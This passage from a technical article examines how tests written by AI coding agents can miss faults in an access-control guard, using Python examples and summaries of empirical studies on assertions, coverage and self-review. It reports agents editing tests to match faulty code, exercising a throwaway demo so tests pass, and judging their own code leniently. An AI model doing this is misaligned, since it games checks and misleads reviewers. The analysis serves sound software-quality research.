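def test_stranger_export():
    result = export_many(bob, [alice_doc.id])
    assert result is not None
    assert isinstance(result, list)
```

The test uses the right user and document for R1, and the guard runs. But the assertions pass for any list, including one that contains Alice's document. A reviewer can find this pattern by writing down the wrong result, here a list with one document in it, and checking whether the assertions would reject it.

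In their study of agents' pull requests, Banik and colleagues sorted tests by their assertions into five weak categories (W1 to W5) and three strong ones (S1 to S3). The table applies each definition to Bob's request for Alice's document, where `result` is the returned list.

| Category | Example | Fails if the guard allows everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| W1: no assertion | `export_many(bob, ids)` | No |
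| W2: existence only | `assert result is not None` | No |
| W3: true or false only | `assert not result` | Yes |
| W4: calls to a mock only | `guard.assert_called_once()` | No, the mock has replaced the guard |
| W5: match with a saved earlier result | `assert result == snapshot` | Yes, if the saved result was correct |
| S1: comparison of values | `assert result == []` | Yes |
| S2: error, containment or type | `assert isinstance(result, list)` | No |
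| S3: two or more strong kinds | `isinstance(result, list)` and `len(result) <= 1` | No |

The weak assertion in W3 is enough to catch the fault, because an empty list counts as false in Python. The pair in S3 has the highest rank but misses the fault, because a list holding only Alice's document has length 1.

Assertion strength also varied by type of task in that study. Only 18.2% of test changes in feature work had strong assertions, against 25.6% in bug fixes and 24.9% in tasks about testing. The bulk export is feature work. Banik and colleagues suggest asking for verification as an explicit goal instead of bundling it into a feature request. Pull requests with only weak assertions were merged 72.6% of the time, compared with 59.7% for those in the top category. But the top-category pull requests were larger and belonged to more popular projects, and after adjustment for such differences,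 their odds of merging were 1.28 times those of pull requests with only weak assertions.

Jhanglani and colleagues report far stronger assertions, classing 85.4% of those written by agents and 88.1% of those written by people as strong. These percentages cover only assertions that their analysis recognised, so a test with no recognised assertions does not lower them. The analysis also handled Python's plain `assert` statement poorly, and they acknowledge that this invalidates the direct comparison between agents and people. Jhanglani and colleagues class `isinstance` as weak, whereas Banik and colleagues class it as strong.

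Many guards refuse access by raising an error, so tests need to check errors carefully. In BlindSpotEval, tests detected 84.2% of changes to returned values but only 62.5% of changes to the type of error. Shi and colleagues point to assertions that accept any error. Suppose the page that displays single documents refuses strangers with a `PermissionError`. A test with `pytest.raises(Exception)` will pass on that error, but it will also pass if a misspelt variable name crashes the program before it reaches the guard. The test should name `PermissionError` so that it fails in the second case.

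A test that checks only the expected field of a reply can miss a leak elsewhere in it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes a test that converts the whole output to text and asserts that the identifying values appear nowhere in it. A similar test for documents could put a distinctive phrase in Alice's document and search the entire reply Bob receives for it.

### A test that runs other code than the change

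```python
def export_docs(user, ids):
    docs = [store.get(i) for i in ids]
    return [d for d in docs if d.owner_id == user.id]

def test_stranger_gets_nothing():
    assert export_docs(bob, [alice_doc.id]) == []
```

The test has the right user and a strict assertion, but it would pass even if `export_many` did not exist, because it runs `export_docs`, a simplified copy the agent wrote in the test file. In less obvious cases, a test calls the old single-document page or imports an earlier version of the module.

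*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which researchers asked coding agents for a software library. When the agents could run the tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. The tests still passed because they exercised the demo.

A reviewer's first clue that a test misses the protected path is that the changed function's name does not appear in the test. This doesn't prove the path is missed, but it is a reason to look further, because a test can reach a function through other code. Canedo missed such indirect calls when sorting tests by the modules they imported. The tests for one component never imported it and ran it through the aircraft physics code instead, so they seemed to detect only 21% of the planted faults when they actually detected 89%.

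To check which tests run `export_many`, a reviewer can put `raise RuntimeError` on its first line and run the suite. Any test that still passes does not run the function, unless it accepts any error. With the same change in `may_read`, T1 fails while T2 and T3 pass, which confirms that only T1 reaches the guard. A coverage tool collects the same information without changing the program.

### A test that searches the source text

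```python
def test_export_checks_permissions():
    source = inspect.getsource(export_many)
    assert "may_read(user, doc)" in source
```

This test searches the function's source text for the call to the guard, but never exports a document. It would still pass if the call were in a comment, if the function ignored the guard's result, or if `may_read` allowed everyone. It would fail if a programmer renamed `doc` to `document`, even though the protection would be unchanged. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* showed that security benchmarks have contained tests of this kind.

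A test that reads the source code instead of running it usually calls `inspect.getsource`, `read_text` or `open("exports.py")`, often followed by a search for a word or pattern. The reviewer should check whether the test runs the function and examines what it returns. If it doesn't, it meets none of the obligations, however precisely it describes the guard.

Text searches can help find code to review. A script could list every function that calls `store.get` without mentioning `may_read`, and a reviewer could check each new entry for a missing guard. A function could be absent from the list and still have a broken guard, so the route would still need a test in which Bob asks for Alice's document.

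## Choosing who writes the tests and what they are shown

Suppose the agent had also written the guard, and had taken "not locked" to mean only that nobody may edit a locked document. Its guard would then check ownership alone:

```python
def may_read(user, doc):
    return user.role == "admin" or doc.owner_id == user.id
```

If the same agent goes on to test locked documents, it may well write this:

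```python
def test_owner_exports_locked_document():
    assert len(export_many(alice, [locked_doc.id])) == 1
```

`locked_doc` belongs to Alice. The test sends the request in R2, runs the real guard and checks the part of the result that is wrong, so it meets all four conditions for exposing a fault. It passes anyway because its expected result is wrong too. It will fail once somebody repairs the guard, and a developer who trusts the suite may then undo the repair.

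### How code and tests come to share an error

The code can be the source of the shared error. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything already in the conversation influences the next token, including code the model has just written. When the model writes a test's expected result, it can take that result from the code as easily as from the requirement.

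A misread requirement can have the same effect even if the model cannot see the code, because it may misread the same sentence twice.

The agent typically runs its tests and keeps editing until they pass, which may add to the problem. If a test fails because it doesn't match the code, the agent can make it pass by changing the test instead of repairing the code. Training that rewards passing tests could strengthen this habit.

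Researchers have directly measured the influence of visible code. The evidence on repeated misreadings is less direct, and the role of the reward remains a conjecture because none of the studies below varied it. None of these explanations requires intent, and a person who copies a program's output into a test makes the same mistake.

### Tests written with the code in view

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used five models, mostly from the cheaper tiers, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models first wrote ten programs for each task in three public benchmarks. The researchers kept only programs that gave wrong answers but failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

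They then asked for tests in two ways. In the first, which imitated ordinary work with a coding agent, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the original request and the faulty program. In the second, the user asked in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults in the first case and 25% in the second. Every model did better in the fresh conversation, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

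The conversations the paper compares differ in what the model is shown, though the paper presents them as testing after coding and testing before it. A team that already has the code can still start a new conversation and give the model only the description.

Showing the model the description alongside the code is not enough. It raised detection by an average of 1.9 points over showing the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap either. With the self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults. Line coverage was above 95% in most conditions, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference in fault detection.

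Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering and detecting a fault. A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs give different outputs at the point the test checks. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. The locked-document test triggers the fault because the faulty program returns one document and the correct program returns none, but it doesn't detect the fault because it requires one document. The suites written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, but they detected the most. This suggests that seeing the code helps a model choose inputs that trigger faults but misleads it about the correct output, although the researchers did not directly measure whether the assertions were correct.

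The improvement suggests that the model had missed these faults because it could see the code, rather than because it misread the requirements. A fresh conversation hides the code but doesn't change how the model reads a requirement. The other 75% of faults still went undetected. Some of those misses may come from repeated misreadings, and others from inputs that no test tried.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found a similar effect with real bugs. They used 318 methods from 17 open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a repaired version. Eleven models wrote tests from one version or the other, and the researchers ran every test on both. A test can have four outcomes, shown here for the guard without a lock check.

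| Faulty version | Repaired version | What the test does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Gives no information about the fault | T1: Alice exports an unlocked document |
| Fail | Pass | Exposes the fault | Alice's locked document must not appear |
| Pass | Fail | Confirms the fault | Alice's locked document must appear |
| Fail | Fail | Raises a false alarm | Alice's locked document must cause a `PermissionError` |

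Of the tests written from buggy code, only 2.98% exposed the bug, while 3.84% confirmed it. When the models saw the repaired code instead, 8.51% of their tests exposed the bug and 0.46% confirmed it. Nobody has the repaired code when they need the tests, so the second pair of figures is useful only for measuring how much harm the buggy code did.

Tests that confirm a bug are still a small minority of passing tests. Among tests that passed on the buggy version, 93.8% also passed on the repaired one. Zhao and colleagues therefore criticise an earlier metric from Huang and colleagues that counts every pass on buggy code as a sign that the code misled the model. Most passing tests in Zhao and colleagues' data resemble T1, in that they are correct but give no information about the fault.

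They also checked whether the code in view makes a confirming test more probable. For a test T with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and code C, the score is the average log probability of a token:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each comparison uses the same test and changes only the code. Under DeepSeek-V3, confirming tests scored −1.21 on average after the buggy code and −1.31 after the repaired code. That difference of 0.10 means each token was about 10% more probable, on average, after the buggy code. Exposing tests showed the opposite pattern, scoring −1.30 after the buggy code and −1.23 after the repaired code. Two other scoring models gave similar results, and none of the three scored tests written by its own developer's models.

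A more capable model may be more prone to this error. Models in reasoning mode wrote confirming tests 4.61% of the time, against 2.94% for the others. Models that wrote more exposing tests from repaired code also tended to write more confirming tests from buggy code (r = 0.90). This may be because a model that reads code accurately also reproduces the code's faults in its tests.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the buggy code with a description. The same model wrote the description from that code, with instructions to state the intended behaviour without quoting the code.

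| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that exposed the bug | Tests that confirmed it | Methods with at least one exposing test, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.17% | 3.80% | 52 |
| Description only | 4.50% | 2.69% | 73 |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% | 55 |

Every row also includes surrounding details, such as the method's name and parameters. The description helped much more in place of the code than alongside it. Even with neither, the models exposed bugs in more methods than when they were shown the buggy code.

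However, models sometimes write tests that don't match the code they see. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) made more than 22,000 altered versions of programs and asked models for tests. On the unaltered programs, the tests all passed and covered 79.3% of lines. When an alteration changed a program's behaviour, some of the new tests failed, and over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, which means they described the old behaviour.

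A test that still requires the old refusal exposes a mistake if someone deleted the lock check by accident, but it is out of date if the company has decided that owners may export locked documents. You can't tell from the code alone which case applies. The study also found that coverage and pass rates fell after edits that left behaviour unchanged, and concludes that the models respond mainly to how much the code's text changed.

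### What agents use their own tests for

An agent's reason for writing a test also matters. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,000 runs in which agents using six models from late 2025 tried to resolve reported issues in Python projects. The agents could choose whether to write tests.

Their test files contained far more statements that print a value than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the issues it solved. A print lets the agent inspect what the program does, but it cannot make a test fail. More than half of the assertions required an exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2% of assertions, depending on the model, checked for a range, an approximate value or an expected error. Testing a guard that refuses by raising an error requires a check for that error.

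Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more issues. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then changed the instructions for four models, encouraging two to write test files and discouraging the other two. Each model solved between 0 and 13 fewer of the 500 issues, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the tests were useless, since the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

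Many of these files seem to have served as working notes. They can help an agent understand a program but still be a poor record of what the program must refuse. A reviewer who finds such a file in a change should check how many assertions it contains before treating it as a test suite.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much an agent's own passing tests reveal about its work. They gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. After each request, they checked the result with hidden tests from the projects' developers.

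The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the rate for the remaining submissions must be about 9%, so submissions that followed a pass were only slightly less likely to fail. This comparison leaves out mistakes that the agent found through testing and repaired before it submitted, but it does show that a final pass is weak evidence for someone deciding whether to accept the work.

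### Tests from the specification alone

The drawback of hiding the code is that the test writer must guess whatever the specification leaves open. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write suites from a specification alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. Only 30% to 56% of the suites passed, depending on the model. Some suites did not run, but 76% to 89% did, and at least a third of each model's suites ran but failed on the correct code.

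The same suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations. Claude Fable 5's suites had the lowest rejection rate, although they accepted correct code most often. The rejection rates are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. The interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 1% to 29%.

These results are compatible with the better detection that Konstantinou and colleagues found. In their study, one sound test was enough to detect a fault even if other tests in the suite were wrong, whereas in BOBA one wrong test was enough to make a suite reject correct code. A suite written from the specification alone can therefore contain more useful tests and still raise too many false alarms.

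A test of the export function can raise a false alarm if its writer knows only that strangers may not receive Alice's document. The writer could reasonably expect a `PermissionError`, but the function leaves the document out of the list instead, so the test fails on correct code. Obligation R1 prevents this by stating what a refusal looks like. The test writer also needs the function's name, its parameters and the form of its result, which can all be given without showing the body of `may_read`.

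An incomplete specification is a poor reason to show the code to the model writing the tests. On one benchmark, Konstantinou and colleagues made the task descriptions vaguer, and tests generated from these descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests generated from the original descriptions and the code. The tasks were basic Python exercises, whose intention a model can often guess, but a company's rule about locked documents is harder to guess.

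When a test written from the specification fails, someone has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong. If the agent that wrote the code decides, its reading of the requirement again determines both the test and the code.

### A second model

A different model may still make the same mistakes. The main evidence for this comes from *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied small programs that need repair after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Four models chose repairs from menus of code fragments. A check with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs that the menus allowed.

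Each model also wrote its own test inputs from the release notes before it made any repair. With these added to the check, about a third of the wrong repairs from each of the three weaker models still passed. With inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model that had not seen the program, only 5% to 17% passed.

GPT-5.6-luna was also the most capable of the four models and produced usable inputs for more tasks, so this result may not reflect an advantage of independent testers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared all the models on the 21 tasks where each had at least one usable input. On average, a model's own inputs let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs, and another model's inputs let through 18.7%. They found no sign that a model's tests are especially likely to miss its own errors, and they conclude that the test writer's ability may matter more than its independence.

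They call this a hypothesis because they made the comparison after seeing the results, and it included only 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model. Their data also contain two sets of inputs that GPT-5.6-luna wrote from the same prompt. On the shared tasks, one set let through 2.9% of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs and the other let through 15.7%. That gap between two runs of the same model is much larger than the gap between a model's own inputs and other models' inputs.

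The design also rules out the main ways that tests end up matching the code they check. The old program supplied every expected result, and the models wrote the test inputs before the repair existed. A model could still overlook the same case in both the inputs and the repair, but it could not copy a faulty result from its code into a test.

An addendum to the study comes closer to ordinary practice by having each of three models write a complete program and its tests, with expected results, in a single response. Of GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly, 15 passed both the typical check and the model's own tests. For the two weaker models, 9 of 43 and 10 of 65 did. The numbers are small, and the weaker models' tests also rejected many correct programs. Still, the results fit the finding of Zhao and colleagues that more capable models can write tests that agree more closely with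 faulty code.

BOBA offers further evidence that some models judge their own code differently from other models' code. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished implementations without being told which model wrote them, and allowed them to write and run tests. The three GPT reviewers each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of other models'. They were also less likely to reject their own correct implementations, which suggests that they are lenient towards familiar code in general, more than that they miss particular errors. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference.

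Changing the reviewer did not solve the problem either. The experiment paired each wrong implementation with a correct one from the same model, and the best reviewer judged both correctly in only 19% of pairs. Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. When two models both failed in a sequence of requests, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions of their failures were unrelated.

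The evidence favours using the most capable test writer available and hiding the code from it. A second model is worth using if it is stronger, but a weaker one adds little merely by being different.

### A person

People also favour inputs that a program should accept, so having a person write the tests doesn't guarantee a refusal test. Still, in *Accepted but Wrong*, the researchers wrote one input per task from the release notes, aimed at the documented change, and this reduced the share of wrong repairs that passed from 41% to 6.5%. With up to three inputs per task from GPT-5.6-luna, the share was 7.0%.

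The human result may look better than it should because the same researchers designed the tasks and the hidden checks. They later added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs. Of the 297 such repairs in the test set, 31 (10.4%) passed the human input and 24 passed the model's inputs, but only 10 passed both, so each source caught some that the other missed.

A person's main advantage is the authority to say what the program should do. For the export, someone responsible for the product could write down the expected results for A1, R1 and R2. A model in a fresh conversation can turn these into code and propose further inputs. The person then needs to read only three expected results closely, which is more realistic than reading a hundred generated tests that way.

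### Tests that nobody has seen fail

A well-known argument from test-driven development is about a test's history rather than its author. The programmer writes a test before the feature exists and watches it fail. The failure is evidence that the test responds to the missing feature, which makes the later pass more meaningful. When a model writes tests for finished code, they usually pass at once, so that evidence is missing. Reading the tests is a weak substitute, because reviewers overlook assertions that cannot fail. On this view, the team should write the tests first, or briefly break the finished code to see whether the tests fail.

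The reasoning is sound but limited. A passing test is evidence that a guard works only if the test would be less likely to pass with the guard broken. T1 passes whether or not the guard works, so its pass is not evidence that the guard works.

But seeing a test fail once isn't enough. Before the agent writes `export_many`, all three of its tests fail because there is no function to call, and they pass once it exists. Those failures show only that the tests depend on the function. A team that watched all three tests go from failing to passing would still not know how the function treats strangers or locked documents.

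A test can also fail because its expected result is wrong. The addendum to *Accepted but Wrong* provides some evidence that a failure before the repair does little to separate sound tests from mistaken ones. Out of well over a hundred unrepaired programs for each of the three models, only 5, 3 and 7 passed all of the model's own tests, so almost every set of tests would have shown a failure before the repair. Yet the same models' tests rejected 65%, 49% and 13% of correct programs.

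The argument therefore also requires that the failure come from the fault in question and that the test pass on code known to be right. For R2, the test should fail when someone deletes `and not doc.locked` and pass when they put it back. The agent's test at the start of this section passes without that condition and fails with it.

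## Measuring whether the tests reach the path

A reviewer can read three tests, but a suite may contain hundreds, so the reviewer needs another way to find which ones run the protected path. Coverage tools record which parts of a program run during the tests and report a percentage, which depends heavily on what the tool counts. On the measures below, T1, T2 and T3 score between 0.15% and 100%, although none of them tests a refusal.

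| Measure | Formula | Result for T1 to T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | executable lines run / executable lines | 8 / 8 = 100% |
| Diff coverage | added executable lines run / added executable lines | 8 / 8 = 100% |
| Branch coverage | branch outcomes taken / possible branch outcomes | 5 / 6 = 83% |
| Condition coverage of `may_read` | condition outcomes observed / (2 × conditions) | 3 / 6 = 50% |
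| Path coverage, up to one document | routes followed / possible routes | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| Path coverage, up to ten documents | routes followed / possible routes | 3 / 2,048 = 0.15% |

The line counts are for the body of `export_many`. A tool would also count the `def` line, which runs when Python loads the file.

### Lines, branches and conditions

Coverage.py, a widely used Python tool, receives an event from the interpreter for each line that runs and stores the line number. It then reads the list of executable lines from the compiled file and reports those that never ran as uncovered. To get diff coverage, a script compares this report with the code change and keeps only the added lines.

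A branch outcome is one of the places a program can go next from a line with a choice. `export_many` has three such lines with two outcomes each: the format is known or unknown, the list has another document or it doesn't, and the guard allows access or refuses it. Coverage.py measures branches by recording pairs of line numbers, a line and the one that ran after it. It works out the possible branches from the structure of the source code. If the `def` line is line 1, the tests produce every branch pair except (7, 5), where the guard refuses access and the program returns to the top of the loop without exporting anything.

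Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* illustrates the same pattern with a function in which every line runs but the `if` condition is never false. Clover, a Java tool from Atlassian, collects the information differently, by recording whether each condition was true at least once and false at least once during the run.

Line coverage can reveal a missing refusal only if the refusal has a line of its own. The agent could have written the end of the loop like this:

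```python
        if not may_read(user, doc):
            continue
        out.append(render(doc, fmt))
```

The function behaves as before, but the tests now run 8 of 9 lines because no test reaches `continue`. Only the first version would meet a 100% line coverage requirement.

Branch coverage reveals the gap in both versions, but it is too coarse to check the conditions inside the guard, `may_read`. Adding one test in which Bob requests Alice's document brings `export_many` to six of six branch outcomes. The suite then has full line and branch coverage but still no test for a locked document. Branch coverage misses this because it tracks jumps between lines, and `may_read` is a single `return` line.

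Condition coverage measures whether each condition in that line has been both true and false. A tool collects it by inserting code that records the value of each condition. The three conditions in `may_read` are that the user is an administrator, the user owns the document, and the document is unlocked. In T1 the first is false and the other two are true, which covers three of the six outcomes. R1 and R2 cover two more, and a request from an administrator covers the last.

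A stricter version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires for each condition a pair of tests showing that changing that condition alone changes the decision. Four requests are enough for `may_read`: A1, R1, R2, and an administrator's request for someone else's unlocked document. A team has already nearly met MC/DC for the guard if each request in its refusal obligations fails only one condition.

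All of these measures take their denominator from the code, so they can't count a missing check. If someone removes the call to `may_read` from the export, only four branch outcomes remain, and T1 to T3 take all of them. Removing the protection therefore raises branch coverage from 83% to 100%. Condition coverage has the same weakness. If a guard was written without a lock check, tests can reach full condition coverage without requesting a locked document.

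### Why full path coverage is impractical

Path coverage counts whole routes through the program. Suppose `may_read` is a single yes-or-no step. An unknown format ends the function at once, which is one route. A list of k documents gives 2^k routes, because the guard can allow or refuse each document. For lists of up to n documents, the total is

1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n) = 2^(n+1)

`export_many` has four possible routes when the list contains at most one document. The tests cover the unknown format, the empty list and the allowed document, but not the refused document. With up to ten documents there are 2,048 routes, and with up to twenty there are more than two million. The function accepts lists of any length, so the number of routes is infinite unless we limit the length considered. Most of the extra routes only repeat the same two decisions in a different order.

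Prime path coverage is a compromise. A prime path never visits the same point twice, except that it may end where it began, and it is not part of a longer such path. According to *Efficient Prime Paths Generation* (2026), every route through a program is a combination of prime paths, much as every whole number above one is a product of primes. Kvalsvik (2025), in *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, describes adding the measure to version 15 of the GCC compiler. Prime path coverage requires tests that skip each loop, enter it, and go round it more than once. Kvalsvik also shows that a suite with full prime path coverage satisfies MC/DC.

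If each unbranched run of lines counts as one step, `export_many` has ten prime paths, and T1 to T3 follow five. Four tests can follow all ten: T2, T3, an export of two permitted documents and an export of two forbidden ones. With good assertions, these tests would expose a missing guard. They would not expose the faulty rewrite that checks only the first document in a request, because the correct answer is the same for both documents in each list. The number of prime paths can still grow quickly, doubling with each `if` statement in a series of independent ones.

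### Counting obligations

The list of obligations offers a denominator that doesn't come from the code:

obligation coverage = obligations reached / obligations listed

A test reaches an obligation if it sends the request the obligation describes through the named entry point and the real guard runs on that request. T1 reaches A1, and no test reaches R1 or R2, so the export suite scores 1 of 3, or 33%. Reporting refusals separately, here 0 of 2, is useful because many reached acceptances could hide unreached refusals in the overall score.

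The list of obligations also grows more slowly than the number of routes. If the page that displays single documents follows the same policy, it adds three obligations, whereas each additional document in an export doubles the number of routes.

No standard tool collects this measure, but a small wrapper around the guard can do it during test runs:

```python
seen = set()
real = exports.may_read

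def recorder(user, doc):
    seen.add((user.role == "admin", doc.owner_id == user.id, doc.locked))
    return real(user, doc)

exports.may_read = recorder
```

The wrapper records in `seen` whether the user is an administrator, whether they own the document and whether it is locked. It then calls the real guard and returns its result. A1 corresponds to `(False, True, False)`, R1 to `(False, False, False)` and R2 to `(False, True, True)`. After T1, T2 and T3 run, `seen` contains only A1's tuple.

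A test that mocks `exports.may_read` also replaces the wrapper, so it adds nothing to the score. Neither does a test that calls the guard directly from the module where it is defined. If someone removes the guard from the export, the score falls from 1/3 to 0, while branch coverage rises to 100%.

If a module has several entry points, the wrapper also has to record which one made the call. A team worried about bulk exports could add an obligation to cover a permitted document followed by a forbidden one, and the wrapper would then have to record the order of calls within each request.

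The score covers only the obligations on the list, so leaving one out doesn't lower it. The score is also an upper limit on what the tests check. For example, a test that sends Bob's request for Alice's document reaches R1 even if it asserts only that the result is a list.

### Coverage in agents' pull requests

Teams are more likely to have diff coverage than a list of obligations. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured it for coding agents in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. They collected 4,882 pull requests from five agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no tests.

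The coverage measurements used merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten pull requests by agents. Only 10 of the 14 Java repositories and 34 of the 55 Python ones could be built and measured, which left 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents had added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the added lines.

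The main experiment asked what the agents' own tests contributed. For each pull request with both code and tests, the researchers ran the project's full suite on the finished version. They then undid only the changes to test files and ran the suite again. The program is identical in both runs, so any difference in diff coverage comes from the tests:

gain = diff coverage with the agent's test changes − diff coverage without them

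| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| Average diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests with any gain | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

Most of the gain came from new features. In Java, 14 of 17 feature pull requests gained coverage, and the average gain across all 17 was 47.3 percentage points. In Python, 99 of 364 gained coverage, and the average was 13.0 points.

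The reasons for no gain differ between the languages. In Java, the existing tests often ran every added line already. Dipongkor and colleagues put this share at 42.2%, in a passage about the 41 pull requests without a gain. But no whole number of pull requests out of 41 gives 42.2%, whereas 27 out of all 64 does. If 64 is the right base, 23 of the 37 Java pull requests with room for improvement did improve, which is 62% rather than the headline 35.9%. In the remaining cases without a gain, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, and many pull requests only edited the bodies of existing tests.

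In Python, full coverage by existing tests accounts for only 8% of the cases with no coverage gain. Another 12.4% involved test deletions. In 74.8%, the agent added tests that didn't raise coverage of the lines it changed. Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that these tests exercise other code. That is probably right for many of them, since existing tests left most added Python lines uncovered. But a new test also adds no coverage if it runs only lines that another test already runs. The researchers say that explaining the missing gains remains an open problem.

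In the export example, if no existing test calls `export_many`, T1 to T3 raise coverage of its body from 0 to 8 of 8 lines, a gain of 100 percentage points. A later pull request that added the tests for R1 and R2 would show no gain, although those are the tests that check the protection.

Tools that write tests for uncovered lines have the same limitation. *Change And Cover* (Zhou, 2026) describes ChaCo, which finds the lines that a pull request leaves uncovered and asks a language model for tests that run them. Human reviewers rated the tests 4.70 out of 5 for relevance to the pull request. In the export example, T1 to T3 cover every line, so such a tool would find no lines to write tests for.

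### Untested error handling

Dipongkor and colleagues also calculated a miss rate, the share of lines that no test ran, for each type of added line. For try-catch lines, which handle errors, the miss rate was 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. The Java figure comes from only 43 lines, and the Python figure from 1,356. They labeled each line by its innermost construct, so an assignment inside a catch block counts as an assignment.

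Statements that raise an error more closely resemble a guard's refusal. Tests missed 67.5% of the 80 such lines in Java and 82.3% of the 536 in Python. In Java, they missed only 13.3% of `if` lines. The gap may arise because tests often reach a check without triggering the error behind it, as T1 does with the guard, but the study doesn't match individual `if` lines to the errors they control. In Python, tests missed 90.2% of 204 `continue` statements, which the rewritten export loop uses for refusals. None of these categories separates permission checks from other code, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often agents leave a refusal untested.

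The study has other limits. It excluded repositories that would not build, and the remaining Java projects had a median of 29,000 lines of code, compared with 102,000 for Java projects in the full dataset. The coverage results also omit pull requests that reviewers rejected. Coverage was measured by lines, not branches or assertions, so a test without any assertion can produce a large coverage gain.

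In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in an overlapping collection that the share of agents' pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They caution that the presence of test files doesn't show that the tests cover the code or are effective.

### People's pull requests for comparison

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human comparison, so their results can't show whether agents cover their changes worse than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Java. It compares pull requests that show traces of a coding agent with others from the same repositories that show none, though some of those may include undetected work by agents. The coverage results come from 3,619 merged pull requests that changed tests, across 95 repositories.

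In a typical repository, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in pull requests with an agent and 48.1% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with coverage for agents being anywhere from about 3 points lower to about 9 points higher. In both groups, tests missed roughly half of the new lines, even though all these pull requests changed tests.

Milanese and colleagues found that the tests in an agent's pull request ran 77.4% of the new lines that any test ran. They used JaCoCo, a Java coverage tool, with an addition that saves and resets the data around each test to record which test ran which line. The 77.4% isn't directly comparable to the small gains in the July study by Dipongkor and colleagues, who count only lines that would be uncovered without the new tests. Milanese and colleagues also include lines that older tests run.

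Agents' and people's tests did differ in pull requests that changed only tests. Agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so the result needs confirmation. It would fit a tendency for agents to write tests that run only a narrow part of a class.

Whole-project coverage is too coarse to show whether tests reach a particular path. In a project of 50,000 executable lines, covering the whole body of `export_many` would add only 0.016 percentage points. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita et al., 2026) measured whole-project coverage before and after 531 commits that added tests to three TypeScript projects. Commits with AI-written tests changed statement coverage by an average of +0.072, +0.030 and 0.000 percentage points, while people's commits changed it by −0.090,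 −0.001 and 0.000. The paper concludes that AI tests do as well as people's or better, but it included only 59 AI commits, and a commit can lower the percentage by adding program code along with its tests.

### Comparing the criteria on model-written code

If line coverage is weak, a team might instead require branch coverage or select tests that kill as many mutants as possible. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) compared these three criteria on faults made by language models.

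Five models, mostly inexpensive ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 solutions to tasks from four Python benchmarks. The researchers compared the solutions' outputs with those of reference solutions and found 73,785 faulty programs. They discarded faults that more than a quarter of the available tests could trigger and kept only each model's hardest fault per task, which left 6,066.

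They then had models write a pool of tests for each faulty program and drew suites from it. For line coverage, they picked tests at random, kept each one that raised coverage, and stopped when the suite matched the whole pool's coverage. They used the same method for branch coverage and mutation score, and built 100 suites for each fault and criterion.

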